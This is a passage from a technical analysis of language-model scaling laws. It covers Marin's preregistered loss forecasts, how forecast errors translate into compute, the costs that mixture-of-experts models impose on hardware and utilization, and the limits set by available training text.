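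An architecture that performs worse than the standard one in small tests but better in large ones would be even harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such designs may exist, and we can't tell from the historical record how many researchers have tried and abandoned. Forethought expects them to become easier to notice as budgets grow, because a design with a steeper scaling slope eventually outperforms the standard one even when its developers have tuned it badly.

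## How well small-scale fits have predicted large training runs

Gundlach and colleagues' accounting extends fitted curves by five to eight orders of magnitude, and nobody is likely to train an LSTM large enough to check it. Shorter extrapolations are easier to test. In 2026 the Marin project, which trains language models in public, predicted the loss of several large runs before starting them. Its best forecast was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss, for a run that used about 300 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

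That accuracy is enough to plan a run. Choosing between two architectures is harder, because a small error in predicted loss can correspond to a large error in compute.

### Marin's registered forecasts

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now employs its engineers. The team publicly registers each forecast before the run begins, so nobody can adjust the fit to suit the result.

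Marin's *About Delphi* describes a forecast for Delphi, a suite of dense transformers that all follow one recipe. The team trained models of different sizes at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to about 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, fitted a scaling law to them, and predicted the loss of a 10^23-FLOP run with 25 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens. The fitted budgets spanned a factor of about 100, and the forecast extended a further factor of about 300. The team also trained models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs with several random seeds, which helps separate forecasting errors from ordinary variation between runs.

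Marin then turned to mixture-of-experts models. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion total parameters and 16 billion active ones. The actual loss was lower, according to Backlist, the news digest that carried Liang's post. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the forecast error within 1 percent, so the final loss was probably between 2.23 and 2.25.

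Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that Snowball, a model with 67 billion total and 2 billion active parameters, also finished within 1 percent of its target. Both runs took about 10^23 FLOPs, but the first used about 60 tokens per active parameter and Snowball used 5,000. The forecasts therefore worked at two very different ratios of training tokens to active parameters.

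Marin's largest model has 535 billion total parameters and 23 billion active ones. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena used runs 300 times smaller to forecast its score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), puts the planned compute at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOPs and reports that a scaling ladder of four models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion total parameters, took about 1 percent of that. The ladder helped the team find instabilities as well as predict the loss.

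In early September, Hall wrote that the run was matching the predictions, and pretraining finished on November 5. But the final loss is a weaker test of the scaling law than Delphi's was. Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run, and partway through, the team changed the data mix and the method for exchanging tokens between chips. Those changes could explain a lower loss than predicted. Four models are also very few for estimating a floor, a constant and an exponent.

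### What a loss error is worth in compute

The compute-optimal law, L = E + A(C/C0)^(-γ), provides the conversion. A small error in loss, ΔL, corresponds to an error in compute of

Δ ln C ≈ ΔL / (γ(L - E)).

Because the reducible loss, L - E, is in the denominator, the same error in loss represents more compute as models approach the floor.

In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, a compute-optimal model trained with 10^23 FLOPs has a loss of 2.031 nats, of which 0.214 is reducible. With γ = 0.178, the slope γ(L - E) is 0.038 nats for each factor of e (about 2.7) in compute. At that slope, 1% of the loss, or 0.020 nats, corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in compute.

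Other fits give a steeper slope. For models with 32 experts, Ludziejewski and colleagues found an exponent of 0.098 and a floor of 1.36. With Marin's registered loss of 2.252, these values give a slope of 0.088 nats, so a 1 percent error corresponds to a factor of only 1.3. The table shows both conversions.

| Error in loss | Factor in compute, Besiroglu and colleagues | Factor in compute, Ludziejewski and colleagues |
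|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.5% | 1.3 | 1.14 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 2% | about 3 | 1.7 |

Delphi's forecast was therefore off by at most 5 to 11 percent in compute. If the whole error came from the slope of the curve, the exponent was wrong by only 1 or 2 percent. For a forecast that extrapolates equally far, a 1 percent error in loss could come from an exponent error of about 5 to 10 percent. Chen and colleagues' growing models had an exponent about 5 percent higher than the ordinary transformer's, so a forecast that predicts loss to within 1 percent can't confirm a gain of that size.

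### Predicting one recipe and ranking two

Each of these forecasts tests a single curve, as did Chen and colleagues' run with 7.4 billion parameters. Ranking two architectures depends on the difference between two curves. If each forecast has a typical error s, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the difference is

s√(2(1 - ρ)).

If forecasts for two architectures have equally large typical errors and those errors are independent, the predicted difference between them has a typical error 1.4 times that of one forecast. With a correlation of 0.9, it is less than half that of one forecast. Using the same data, tokenizer and test text for both architectures should raise the correlation, because a slightly wrong estimate of the loss floor then affects both forecasts similarly. Tuning errors are less likely to cancel, since settings that suit one design can harm the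 other. A team can therefore rank two designs correctly from poor forecasts that err in the same way, or wrongly from forecasts that each look accurate.

If two architectures perform equally well at 10^23 FLOPs but their loss forecasts miss by 1 percent in opposite directions, one would seem to need nearly three times as much compute as the other on Besiroglu and colleagues' curve. The same errors could make a real 1.5-fold gain look like a decline in efficiency, because such a gain lowers the loss by only about 0.7 percent. Even a real tenfold gain, which lowers the loss by 3.5 percent, could look less than threefold.

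In Marin's own comparison of expert and dense models, Hall reports that the 129-billion-parameter expert model achieved a theoretical speedup of 6.7 over the dense Delphi recipe, or 3.6 in practice on Marin's chips. This estimate is valuable because both recipes have runs at 10^23 FLOPs. The theoretical speedup lies between the multipliers implied by two scaling laws at that budget, about 3.7 from Ludziejewski and colleagues' law for 32 experts and about 9 from Tian and colleagues' law for fine experts.

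A dense Delphi model would need about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOPs to match the expert model, almost seven times as many as the largest one used. On Besiroglu and colleagues' curve, a 0.2 percent error in the dense model's loss at that budget would put the multiplier between 5.8 and 7.7, and a 1 percent error would put it between about 3 and 14. The comparison is also between two complete recipes, so the experts may not account for the whole gain.

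Developers use scaling ladders to make design choices. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a scaling-focused framework for pretraining decisions, which the company used for a model with a trillion total parameters. For that purpose, a record of how often ladders correctly predicted which of two designs would do better at large scale would be more informative than a record of how accurately they predicted loss.

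### An uncertain floor

A scaling law with the wrong irreducible loss can fit small runs well and still miss badly at large scale. To measure this error, we treat Besiroglu and colleagues' curve as the truth and fit the constant and exponent to its losses at 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, assuming a different irreducible loss for each fit. The table shows the error within the fitted range and at 10^23 FLOPs, the budget of Delphi's largest run.

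| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Error at 3 × 10^19 FLOPs | Error at 10^23 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 1.9% too high | 16% too low |
| 1.6 | 0.143 | 0.5% too high | 3.7% too low |
| 1.817 (correct) | 0.178 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.197 | 0.3% too low | 1.7% too high |

Without a floor, the forecast is 1.71 nats, which is below the true floor and therefore impossible.

With a floor of 1.6, the curve is off by only about half a percent in the middle of the range, which would be easy to mistake for noise, but the fitted exponent is 20 percent too low. An error that large could make a new architecture look revolutionary if it affected only one of the architectures being compared.

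### Curves that bend

In the Chinchilla formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size, but real models may not behave this way. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced a different formula, Farseer, which fitted their measured losses significantly better. When two formulas differ mainly beyond the tested range, we can't choose between them by how well they fit small runs.

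The slope may also change at some scale. A broken power law describes this with two exponents:

L - E = A · C^(-γ1) · [1 + (C/C_b)^(1/s)]^(-(γ2 - γ1)s).

The exponent is γ1 well below the break at C_b and γ2 well above it, and s sets how gradual the change is. If all the runs are far below C_b, they contain almost no information about γ2.

A moderate bend in a scaling curve can be hard to notice even in a large test. If the exponent on Besiroglu and colleagues' curve fell from 0.178 to 0.150 at 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, the loss at 10^23 would be only about 1 percent higher than forecast. Delphi's 0.2 percent error makes a bend of that size unlikely for its recipe below 10^23 FLOPs, unless another error cancelled it. The 1 percent agreement for Marin's expert models is weaker evidence. Neither result rules out a bend at larger budgets, and a different architecture's curve might bend elsewhere.

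### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a scaling law helps decide how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the power near 0.5. Both groups trained transformers and fitted power laws, so most of the disagreement comes from how they ran and analyzed their experiments.

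One cause was the learning-rate schedule. Training usually ends with a low learning rate, which brings the loss down further. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for different training lengths and took losses from partway through long runs, when the rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* explain that this made short runs of small models look worse than they should have, which biased the recommendation towards large models trained on relatively little data.

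GPT-3 followed the old pattern of training a large model on relatively little data, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, a model with a better balance of parameters and tokens could have reached the same loss with about 60 percent of the compute.

The way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters also contributed. They left embeddings out of both model size and compute. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model, and that share shrinks as models grow, so the rest of the model grows faster than the total.

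The effect can be large enough to explain the disagreement. This calculation assumes that Besiroglu and colleagues' law is correct for total parameters, that depth grows in proportion to width, and that embeddings make up a third of the model. The size that minimizes loss then appears to grow as compute to the power 0.72 when embeddings are left out of both model size and compute, compared with 0.51 when they are counted. The one-third share is only illustrative, and the apparent exponent falls back towards 0.51 as models get larger.

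Errors in the fitting software caused a further disagreement within the Chinchilla study. A compute-optimal model reaches a loss of 1.911 at about 10^24 FLOPs under Hoffmann and colleagues' published coefficients, but at 10^25 under Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. The two fits use largely the same experiment, yet they differ by a factor of ten in compute, as much as the architectural gain in question. Their predicted losses at 10^23 FLOPs are only 1.3 percent apart.

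Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, identify another weakness. Many studies train all their models at one or a few ratios of tokens to parameters. If D = kN in every run and the size and data exponents are equal, the loss becomes

L = E + (a + b/k^α)/N^α.

The data then determine the sum in the bracket but not a and b separately, so the fit may predict well at the same ratio of tokens to parameters and fail at another. For example, with the refit's coefficients and a common exponent of 0.36, doubling a and reducing b to compensate leaves the predictions at 20 tokens per parameter unchanged. At 800 tokens per parameter, the same change raises the predicted reducible loss by 53 percent.

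This matters for expert models because developers often train them for much longer than dense models. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model used about 780 tokens per active parameter. The Delphi grid avoids the problem by including unbalanced models. One of them, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, was trained on only about one token per parameter. Clark and colleagues' study had a different flaw. It fixed the training length, so the ratio of tokens to parameters varied, but it always fell as the models grew.

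### Settings that stop working at scale

The best learning rate depends on model size and training length, so results from a ladder that uses the same settings throughout may reflect worsening tuning as well as scale. Marin's dense recipe multiplies the learning rate by (T0/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T0 is 2.5 billion. For the largest Delphi run, which used 628 billion tokens, this factor alone reduces the rate to about a fifth of its value at T0. For the 535-billion-parameter model, the team fitted a new rule that also depends on the model's width and the number of tokens per batch. These rules are extrapolations too, and an error in them can be mistaken for a change in the scaling exponent.

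Chen and colleagues' design lost its exponent advantage under settings borrowed from the ordinary transformer. A researcher who had run only that test would have concluded that the new architecture at most improved the constant.

A little mistuning is enough to produce such a result. Suppose two architectures have the same loss at 10^18 FLOPs and the new one has a 5 percent higher exponent. On Besiroglu and colleagues' curve, the new one's loss at 10^20 FLOPs is only 0.03 nats lower, or about 1.1 percent. Settings that suit the small model but raise the large one's loss by that much would hide the better exponent completely. If the baseline were mistuned this way instead, the experiment would show an exponent gain that didn't exist.

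The best safeguard against settings that get worse as models grow is to tune each architecture separately at more than one scale, although this takes more compute. A registered forecast for a single recipe can't reveal the problem. If the settings get worse at a steady rate, the loss may still follow a smooth curve and match the forecast, even though a better-tuned version would have followed a steeper curve.

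### Too narrow a range of compute

A short ladder makes the floor and the exponent harder to separate. In the earlier example, using a floor of 1.6 instead of 1.817 produced an error of about half a percent within a range of two orders of magnitude. If the ladder covers only 3 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, the error within the range falls to about 0.14 percent, which is harder to detect. The forecast for 10^23 FLOPs is still 3 percent too low, almost as large an error as with the longer ladder.

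*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an analysis of later-stage training on Delphi models, lets readers remove the largest runs from a fit and see its predictions for 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs get worse. More runs within a narrow range of compute reduce random error, but runs across a wider range give much better evidence about curvature.

The usual confidence intervals don't include this kind of uncertainty, because they assume that the chosen formula is correct and that the errors around it follow a simple distribution. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested the standard intervals in a simulation based on data like Pythia's. Beyond the fitted range, the intervals contained the true loss less often than they should have. The small standard errors in many architecture studies are therefore a poor guide to the uncertainty at 10^25 FLOPs.

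### From loss to benchmark scores

Marin forecasts benchmark scores in two steps, as Meta did for Llama 3. It first uses a scaling law to predict a quantity that changes smoothly with compute. For multiple-choice questions, this is the log-probability of the answer choices. For tasks where the model writes its own answer, it is bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts the text. Marin then converts this quantity to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. It used this method to forecast scores on MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval.

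The intermediate step helps because small models score near chance even while they improve. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 10 to 20 percent but gives another answer 40 percent, it still gets the question wrong. In Delphi, accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs. Most of the architecture experiments since 2025 used less compute than that, so on hard benchmarks they can't show directly whether a lower loss makes a model more useful.

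Larger budgets can bring a model to the steep middle of the S-curve relating loss to accuracy, where a small error in loss can become a large error in accuracy. If loss explained the whole MMLU gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, a 1 percent error in loss at their budget would correspond to about 6 points on MMLU. The same error would barely change accuracy near chance or near a perfect score.

The second step also assumes that one curve works for every model, including new architectures. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests this is only roughly true. Ling-mini-beta and the dense model it was compared with had almost the same loss but very different BBH scores, and the looped models in *SMELT* generally scored better than predicted from their loss. *Olmo Hybrid*'s compute multiplier was 1.5 when measured by loss and 2.0 when measured by MMLU accuracy. Developers would need to check the curve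 again for a new architecture, preferably on several tasks.

Benchmarks can also make the gain from architecture look larger than it is. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that Snowball's base model beats the earlier dense Marin 32B on the benchmarks chosen for that model's launch, using a tenth of the FLOPs, but the two models differ in much more than their experts. Hall recalls that the team chose the 32B model's settings hastily and had to repair the run after sudden jumps in loss. Part of the tenfold saving may therefore come from the 32B model being a poor baseline. The 6.7-fold speedup over Delphi is a fairer estimate because Delphi's recipe was already well tuned.

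Feuer also compares Snowball with other developers' models after further training, adjusting their benchmark ranks for compute. Snowball has the best average rank, but its lead over the second-best model is not statistically significant. Feuer calls the science behind such comparisons immature and uses them mainly to improve forecasts of benchmark scores.

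## Limits set by hardware, memory and data

A compute multiplier counts FLOPs, but developers pay for time on a cluster of chips. How much training they get for that time depends on utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. If a new architecture has a compute multiplier of M, it saves chip time by a factor of

M × (new utilization / old utilization).

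Sparse models use hardware less efficiently than dense ones, so they reduce training time much less than they reduce compute. Hall reports a theoretical speedup of 6.7 and an actual speedup of 3.6 for Marin's 129-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which implies that its utilization was only 54 percent of the dense model's. For *OLMoE*, the reductions in FLOPs and training time imply a ratio of about two thirds. At 54 percent, an architecture would need a compute multiplier of nearly 19 to train ten times faster.

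### What a sparse model costs beyond FLOPs

A sparse model must keep every expert in memory, and training takes much more memory than the weights alone. In a common setup, each parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the optimizer's running averages. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, calculates that Marin's 535-billion-parameter model needs almost 8 TiB (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Each of Marin's B200 chips has 0.18 TiB. A dense model with the same 23 billion active parameters would fit on two. These estimates exclude the intermediate results that the chips store for the backward pass.

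Developers therefore have to divide a sparse model among many chips. One method, fully sharded data parallelism, gives each chip a slice of every layer, and the chips collect the rest of a layer from one another just before they use it. With expert parallelism, each expert stays where it is and the chips send the tokens to it. In Marin's model, moving the tokens transfers less data than moving the weights. The experts in one layer take up about 22 gigabytes, while a chip sends them about 3 gigabytes of vectors and receives about the same amount back.

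NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives a formula for this traffic. Each time the chips exchange tokens, every chip sends about

T · K · h · (P - 1)/P

numbers, where T is the number of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts per token, h the length of a token's vector and P the number of chips that share the experts. With 64 chips, 98 percent of the assignments go to another chip.

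The amount of computation per byte of network traffic depends on the width of an expert, w, which the formula omits. If a token's vector has h numbers, a simple expert has 2hw parameters, and training it on one token takes 12hw FLOPs. The vector crosses the network four times, there and back in both the forward and the backward pass, which comes to 8h bytes at 16 bits per number. The expert therefore does 1.5w FLOPs per byte sent, so narrower experts do less computation for the same traffic.

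On Marin's cluster, a chip can send up to 900 gigabytes per second to other chips in its rack, but only 50 to chips in other racks. A B200 can perform at most 2.25 × 10^15 FLOPs per second. The table compares, at these peak speeds, the time spent on traffic with the time spent on the experts' arithmetic in a block with vectors of length 4,096.

| Expert width | Traffic time within a rack | Traffic time between racks |
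|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (granularity 1) | 0.1 times the arithmetic | 1.8 times |
| 2,048 (granularity 8) | 0.8 times | 15 times |

Chips can hide some of the communication time by computing while they wait for data, and they do arithmetic below their peak speed in practice, which makes the ratios less extreme. But a model with fine-grained experts spread over several racks would still be very slow. NVIDIA estimates that communication can take up to 60 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time if it isn't optimized.

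Uneven loads also waste time. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chip that holds it keeps working, and may run out of memory, while other chips sit idle. To limit this, Marin gave each expert a fixed number of places and dropped any assignments beyond that. Its large run dropped 3.4 percent of assignments, or about one for every four tokens, since each token is assigned to several experts.

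Even with balanced loads, many small experts use a chip inefficiently, because it works best on large matrix multiplications. NVIDIA reports that these multiplications take about 70 percent of the running time in the dense model Llama 3 405B but under 50 percent in DeepSeek-V3. Choosing experts and sorting tokens add about 9 percent to a layer's running time, even after optimization. The processor that issues instructions to the chip can also fall behind, because a sparse model needs more separate operations for the same number of FLOPs.

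It's hard to fix one of these problems without worsening another. Larger batches make the matrix multiplications more efficient, for example, but they need more memory and create more traffic.

### From FLOPs to cluster time

In August 2026 researchers at Amazon built these costs into a scaling law. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* is based on about 150 sparse models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. Its law extends the one from Abnar and colleagues:

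L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 - S)^λ + j/((1 - S)^δ N^γ G^η).

N is the total number of parameters, S is the share of them that a token doesn't use, and G is the granularity. The fitted η is 0.95, so doubling the granularity nearly halves the last term.

To test the law, the researchers fitted it without the tenth of the models that had the most active parameters at each granularity. Its typical error on those models was 0.0078 nats, which supports the law for slightly larger models. But the data determine only two of its eleven coefficients well, β and η, and the others can change together without affecting the fit much. Taken literally, the law also gives sparser models a higher loss floor, 0.58 nats with 95 percent of parameters unused compared with 0.50 for a dense model, so the benefit of sparsity would disappear at some very large budget. This forecast is unreliable because the floor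 depends on the poorly determined coefficients.

For a fixed number of FLOPs, the law predicts that loss keeps falling as sparsity rises, up to the limit of the tested range at about 98 percent. Cluster time gives a different answer. The FLOPs a cluster can deliver are

peak speed × training time × utilization × share of time not lost to interruptions,

and utilization depends on the architecture. To estimate it, the researchers timed individual operations and data transfers on B200 chips, then calculated how long a full training step would take under each way of dividing the model. They compared these estimates with real runs of models with up to 434 billion total parameters on up to 512 chips. The average error was between 9 and 13 percent of the measured utilization.

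By this estimate, the sparsest design needs 1.7 times as long per FLOP on 512 chips as the least sparse one, and the finest experts need 2.66 times as long as the fastest setting. In Krajewski, Chochowski and Korzekwa's tests, fine experts with a granularity of 8 gave a multiplier of about 1.6, so the slowdown from the finest experts would more than cancel that gain on a cluster like Amazon's running the same software.

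The researchers then searched for the best model that 256 chips could train in 20 days. That model had 14.5 billion active parameters, 95.6 percent of its parameters unused and a granularity of 4. At its predicted utilization of only 12.4 percent, the chips could complete 1.23 × 10^23 FLOPs. A denser model with coarser experts would have completed 1.94 × 10^23 FLOPs in the same time but ended with a higher loss. The best design therefore gives up some speed for sparsity, but is less extreme than the design that would look best if only FLOPs were counted. When the researchers varied the training time from 10 to 40 days and the cluster from 128 to 1,024 chips, the best sparsity stayed between 91.5 and 96.3 percent, with no clear trend.

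These searches extrapolate far beyond the runs used in the fit. The 20-day model would use about 150 times the compute of the largest of those runs. Four real training runs provided a more direct test. The table compares their predicted and measured utilization, each relative to the fastest run.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Unused | Granularity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
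| 250 billion | 8.5 billion | 96.6% | 4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 126 billion | 5.6 billion | 95.6% | 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 66 billion | 8.5 billion | 87.2% | 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 66 billion | 7.3 billion | 88.9% | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The predicted order was right, but the two sparsest models lost much less speed than expected. The true optimum may therefore be sparser than the search suggests.

The choice of measure also changed which model looked best. The 126-billion-parameter model had the lower loss for a given number of FLOPs until about 10^22, where the 250-billion-parameter model caught up. Measured by chip time, the larger model moved ahead much earlier. The margins were small, and the Amazon researchers call the result an early validation. The larger model was also the sparser of the two. The smaller model was held back by its finer experts, so the result is evidence against very fine experts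 rather than against sparsity.

### Why Marin put utilization first

Marin's team made a similar trade-off under a deadline. It received 768 chips in mid-July 2026 and had to finish by December, which left about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Dial explains that the team weighed learning efficiency, utilization and the speed of the finished model when choosing an architecture, and that utilization mattered most. Every week the team asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model by December than starting training immediately.

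The run reached 21.5 percent utilization. At that rate, 768 chips deliver about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOPs in 80 days, close to the 2.5 × 10^24 needed to train 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Each percentage point of utilization therefore let the run process about 0.8 trillion tokens. A design that learned 10 percent more efficiently but lowered utilization by three points would have produced a worse model.

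The team also preferred designs it had already tested. Two earlier expert models had trained without sudden jumps in loss, and Dial wanted any design that departed from them to offer a larger advantage. Marin aimed to approach the frontier, not to build the best model available, so a slightly worse model would have been a smaller setback than a failed run. A familiar architecture would also make it easier to apply other groups' experience with reinforcement learning.

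Testing at scale revealed problems that a small comparison of losses would miss. In about one run in ten, a faulty calculation occasionally made the weights of the output layer collapse. An optimizer setting for the embeddings looked fine until the team raised the learning rate by a fifth, which caused growing spikes in the gradients. A compute multiplier doesn't include the work of finding such problems, so a new architecture with a small multiplier may not be worth adopting, even if the multiplier is real.

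Utilization and model size did not always conflict. With fully sharded data parallelism, the largest model that fitted on one rack had 360 billion total parameters. Expert parallelism made a model with 535 billion practical, with about the same number of active parameters. The team also halved the traffic by compressing each token's vector from 6,144 numbers to 3,072 before sending it. By the Kimi K2 developers' figures, 50 percent more experts are worth a multiplier of about 1.15, so the larger model was worthwhile if it reduced utilization by less than 13 percent.

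### A model ten times larger

By the same arithmetic, a model with ten times as many total parameters as Marin's and the same number of active ones would need about 78 TiB of memory, which would take seven racks at 11.6 TiB each. Marin's cluster has the equivalent of twelve racks, so memory alone would not rule out such a model.

Speed is the harder problem. If each layer's experts were spread over seven racks, most of the traffic would travel between racks, on links with one eighteenth of the speed of those inside a rack. The usual alternative is to put different layers on different racks and pass small portions of each batch from one rack to the next. Racks then sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. With P racks and n portions, the simplest schedule adds idle time equal to (P - 1)/n of the working time. For seven racks, that is 86 percent with seven portions and 21 percent with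 28. In Amazon's tests, speed dropped sharply with only about one portion per pipeline stage and stopped improving at around four. But dividing a batch into more portions gives each expert fewer tokens at a time, which makes the matrix multiplications less efficient.

An expert architecture can make a model ten times larger practical without providing anything close to a tenfold gain. At the steady rate in the Kimi figures, ten times more experts give about a twofold gain. If utilization fell by half, the larger model would save no time.

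### Whether new hardware loosens the limits

The strongest reason to expect improvement is that fast links now connect many more chips. According to NVIDIA, experts spread over more than eight chips had to communicate through a slower network on its older H200 system, but its newer racks connect 72 chips with fast links. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, compared one of these racks with a single eight-chip server, both running Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. The rack produced up to 12,587 tokens per second per chip and the server 4,021, a factor of 3.1. Both used the same generation of chip, so the larger group of connected chips probably accounts for most of the difference.

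Software also leaves room for improvement. NVIDIA reports 1,048 trillion FLOPs per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 racks, while Marin's utilization corresponds to about 480 trillion. Some of that difference may come from 8-bit arithmetic, which NVIDIA's software supports. The Amazon study used fairly basic software, and its researchers acknowledge that better code could change which granularity works best.

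One reason for doubt is that SemiAnalysis measured a finished model in use, and training has different bottlenecks. Faster chips also increase the time spent on traffic relative to arithmetic, unless the links speed up as well. Models also grow to fill the available memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up three and a half of Marin's racks.

New hardware has made trillion-parameter expert models much more practical, and it should close part of the gap between savings in FLOPs and savings in time. But it can't raise the multiplier, and it makes the limited supply of text a more pressing problem because faster chips get through it sooner.

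### Sparser models need more text

Compute-optimal sparse models train on more tokens than dense ones. The table gives the best model sizes from Abnar and colleagues for 10^21 FLOPs, along with token counts calculated from C = 6ND. Sparsity here is the share of experts that a token doesn't use.

| Sparsity | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
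| 0% (dense) | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion | 57 billion | 20 |
| 50% | 4.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 69 billion | 29 |
| 75% | 6.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 93 billion | 51 |
| 90% | 12.1 billion | 1.5 billion | 111 billion | 74 |
| 95% | 21.2 billion | 1.3 billion | 128 billion | 99 |

At 95 percent sparsity, the model needs five times as many tokens per active parameter but only 2.2 times as many tokens in total, because it has fewer active parameters.

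With r tokens per active parameter, a compute-optimal run uses √(rC/6) tokens. A supply of U tokens therefore runs out at a budget of

C = 6U²/r.

If r is five times larger, that point comes at one fifth of the compute. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the openly licensed text that Marin collected from 152 datasets. Of the 25.25 trillion tokens, 2.13 trillion were duplicates and a small further amount overlapped with benchmarks. With the remaining 23 trillion tokens, a dense model would reach the limit at about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOPs and a model with 95 percent sparsity at about 3 × 10^25.

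These budgets are rough because the ratios come from much smaller models and change with scale. In Abnar and colleagues' figures, the dense ratio falls from 38 at 10^20 FLOPs to 20 at 10^21. Companies with private or licensed data also have more text than Marin.

The sparse model reaches the limit sooner, but its loss there may be no higher than the dense model's. If experts save a factor of five in compute, the sparse model matches the dense model's loss with one fifth of the budget, and if they save more, its loss is lower. The estimates of this saving at 10^25 FLOPs range from a factor of 2.5 to over 30, so either model could have the lower loss at its limit.

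Developers also often train for longer than is compute-optimal. Marin's largest model uses 780 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run with ten times the compute would need 57 trillion tokens, about two and a half times Marin's supply.

### Training on the same text repeatedly

Developers can get more out of a limited supply of text by training on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* tested this with models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that, at a fixed compute budget, training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. With many more passes, extra compute eventually stopped helping. Because compute-optimal budgets grow with the square of the data, four passes would raise the compute budget that the available text can support by a factor of about 16.

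A model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning it learns details of that text that don't help with new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes unlimited compute and models the lowest loss possible with a given model size and amount of text.

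Stronger regularization can reduce overfitting. The usual method is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best weight decay on repeated text was 30 times the standard value, and that with this setting larger models kept improving on the same data. Combining separately trained models into an ensemble, by averaging their predictions, helped further. In the paper's experiments with 200 million tokens, an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to unlimited model size and ensemble size gave a factor of 5.17.

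In late 2026 Baron and colleagues combined these ideas in one scaling law, which Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, summarize:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R - 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ - F(1 - 1/M)^μ/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ).

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes through them, N the size of each model and M the number of models in the ensemble. The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula, with UR as the total number of tokens. The fourth term is the overfitting penalty, which is zero for a single pass and grows with model size and repetition. The fifth term is the benefit of averaging, which is zero for one model and approaches a ceiling as M grows.

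Some members of the ensemble need no extra training. During the second half of each run, the learning rate rises and falls in cycles, and the researchers save a copy of the model at the low points. They average the copies' predictions and also combine copies from separate runs.

For a fixed amount of text, the Chinchilla rule limits a model to one parameter per 20 tokens, or 250 billion parameters for 5 trillion tokens. Under the new law, the best size keeps growing with compute, and at 10^29 FLOPs it reaches about 7,000 times that figure, or 1.75 quadrillion parameters. This total covers every model in the ensemble, and each model would be far smaller. By the 6ND rule, 10^29 FLOPs could train that many separate parameters for only about two passes through the text. Vegesna and colleagues prescribe several passes, so the total probably counts multiple copies from the same runs.

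The forecast goes far beyond the experiments. At 16 times the fitted compute, the researchers' rules for learning rate and weight decay gave losses within 0.01 nats of the best they found. One of the fits they show used 50 million tokens, and 5 trillion is 100,000 times that. A budget of 10^29 FLOPs is about 40,000 times the compute of Marin's largest run. A small error in any of the exponents could change the recommended size by orders of magnitude.

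The experiments support the general advice to use larger models and stronger regularization when text is scarce. They are less informative about architecture, because the law describes each model by a single size. The law can't show whether the unused parameters of an expert model would lower the loss on repeated text or mainly add to the overfitting. Looping, by contrast, adds computation without adding parameters. It also helped when text was scarce in Chen and colleagues' small tests. Nobody has compared the two approaches at large scale.

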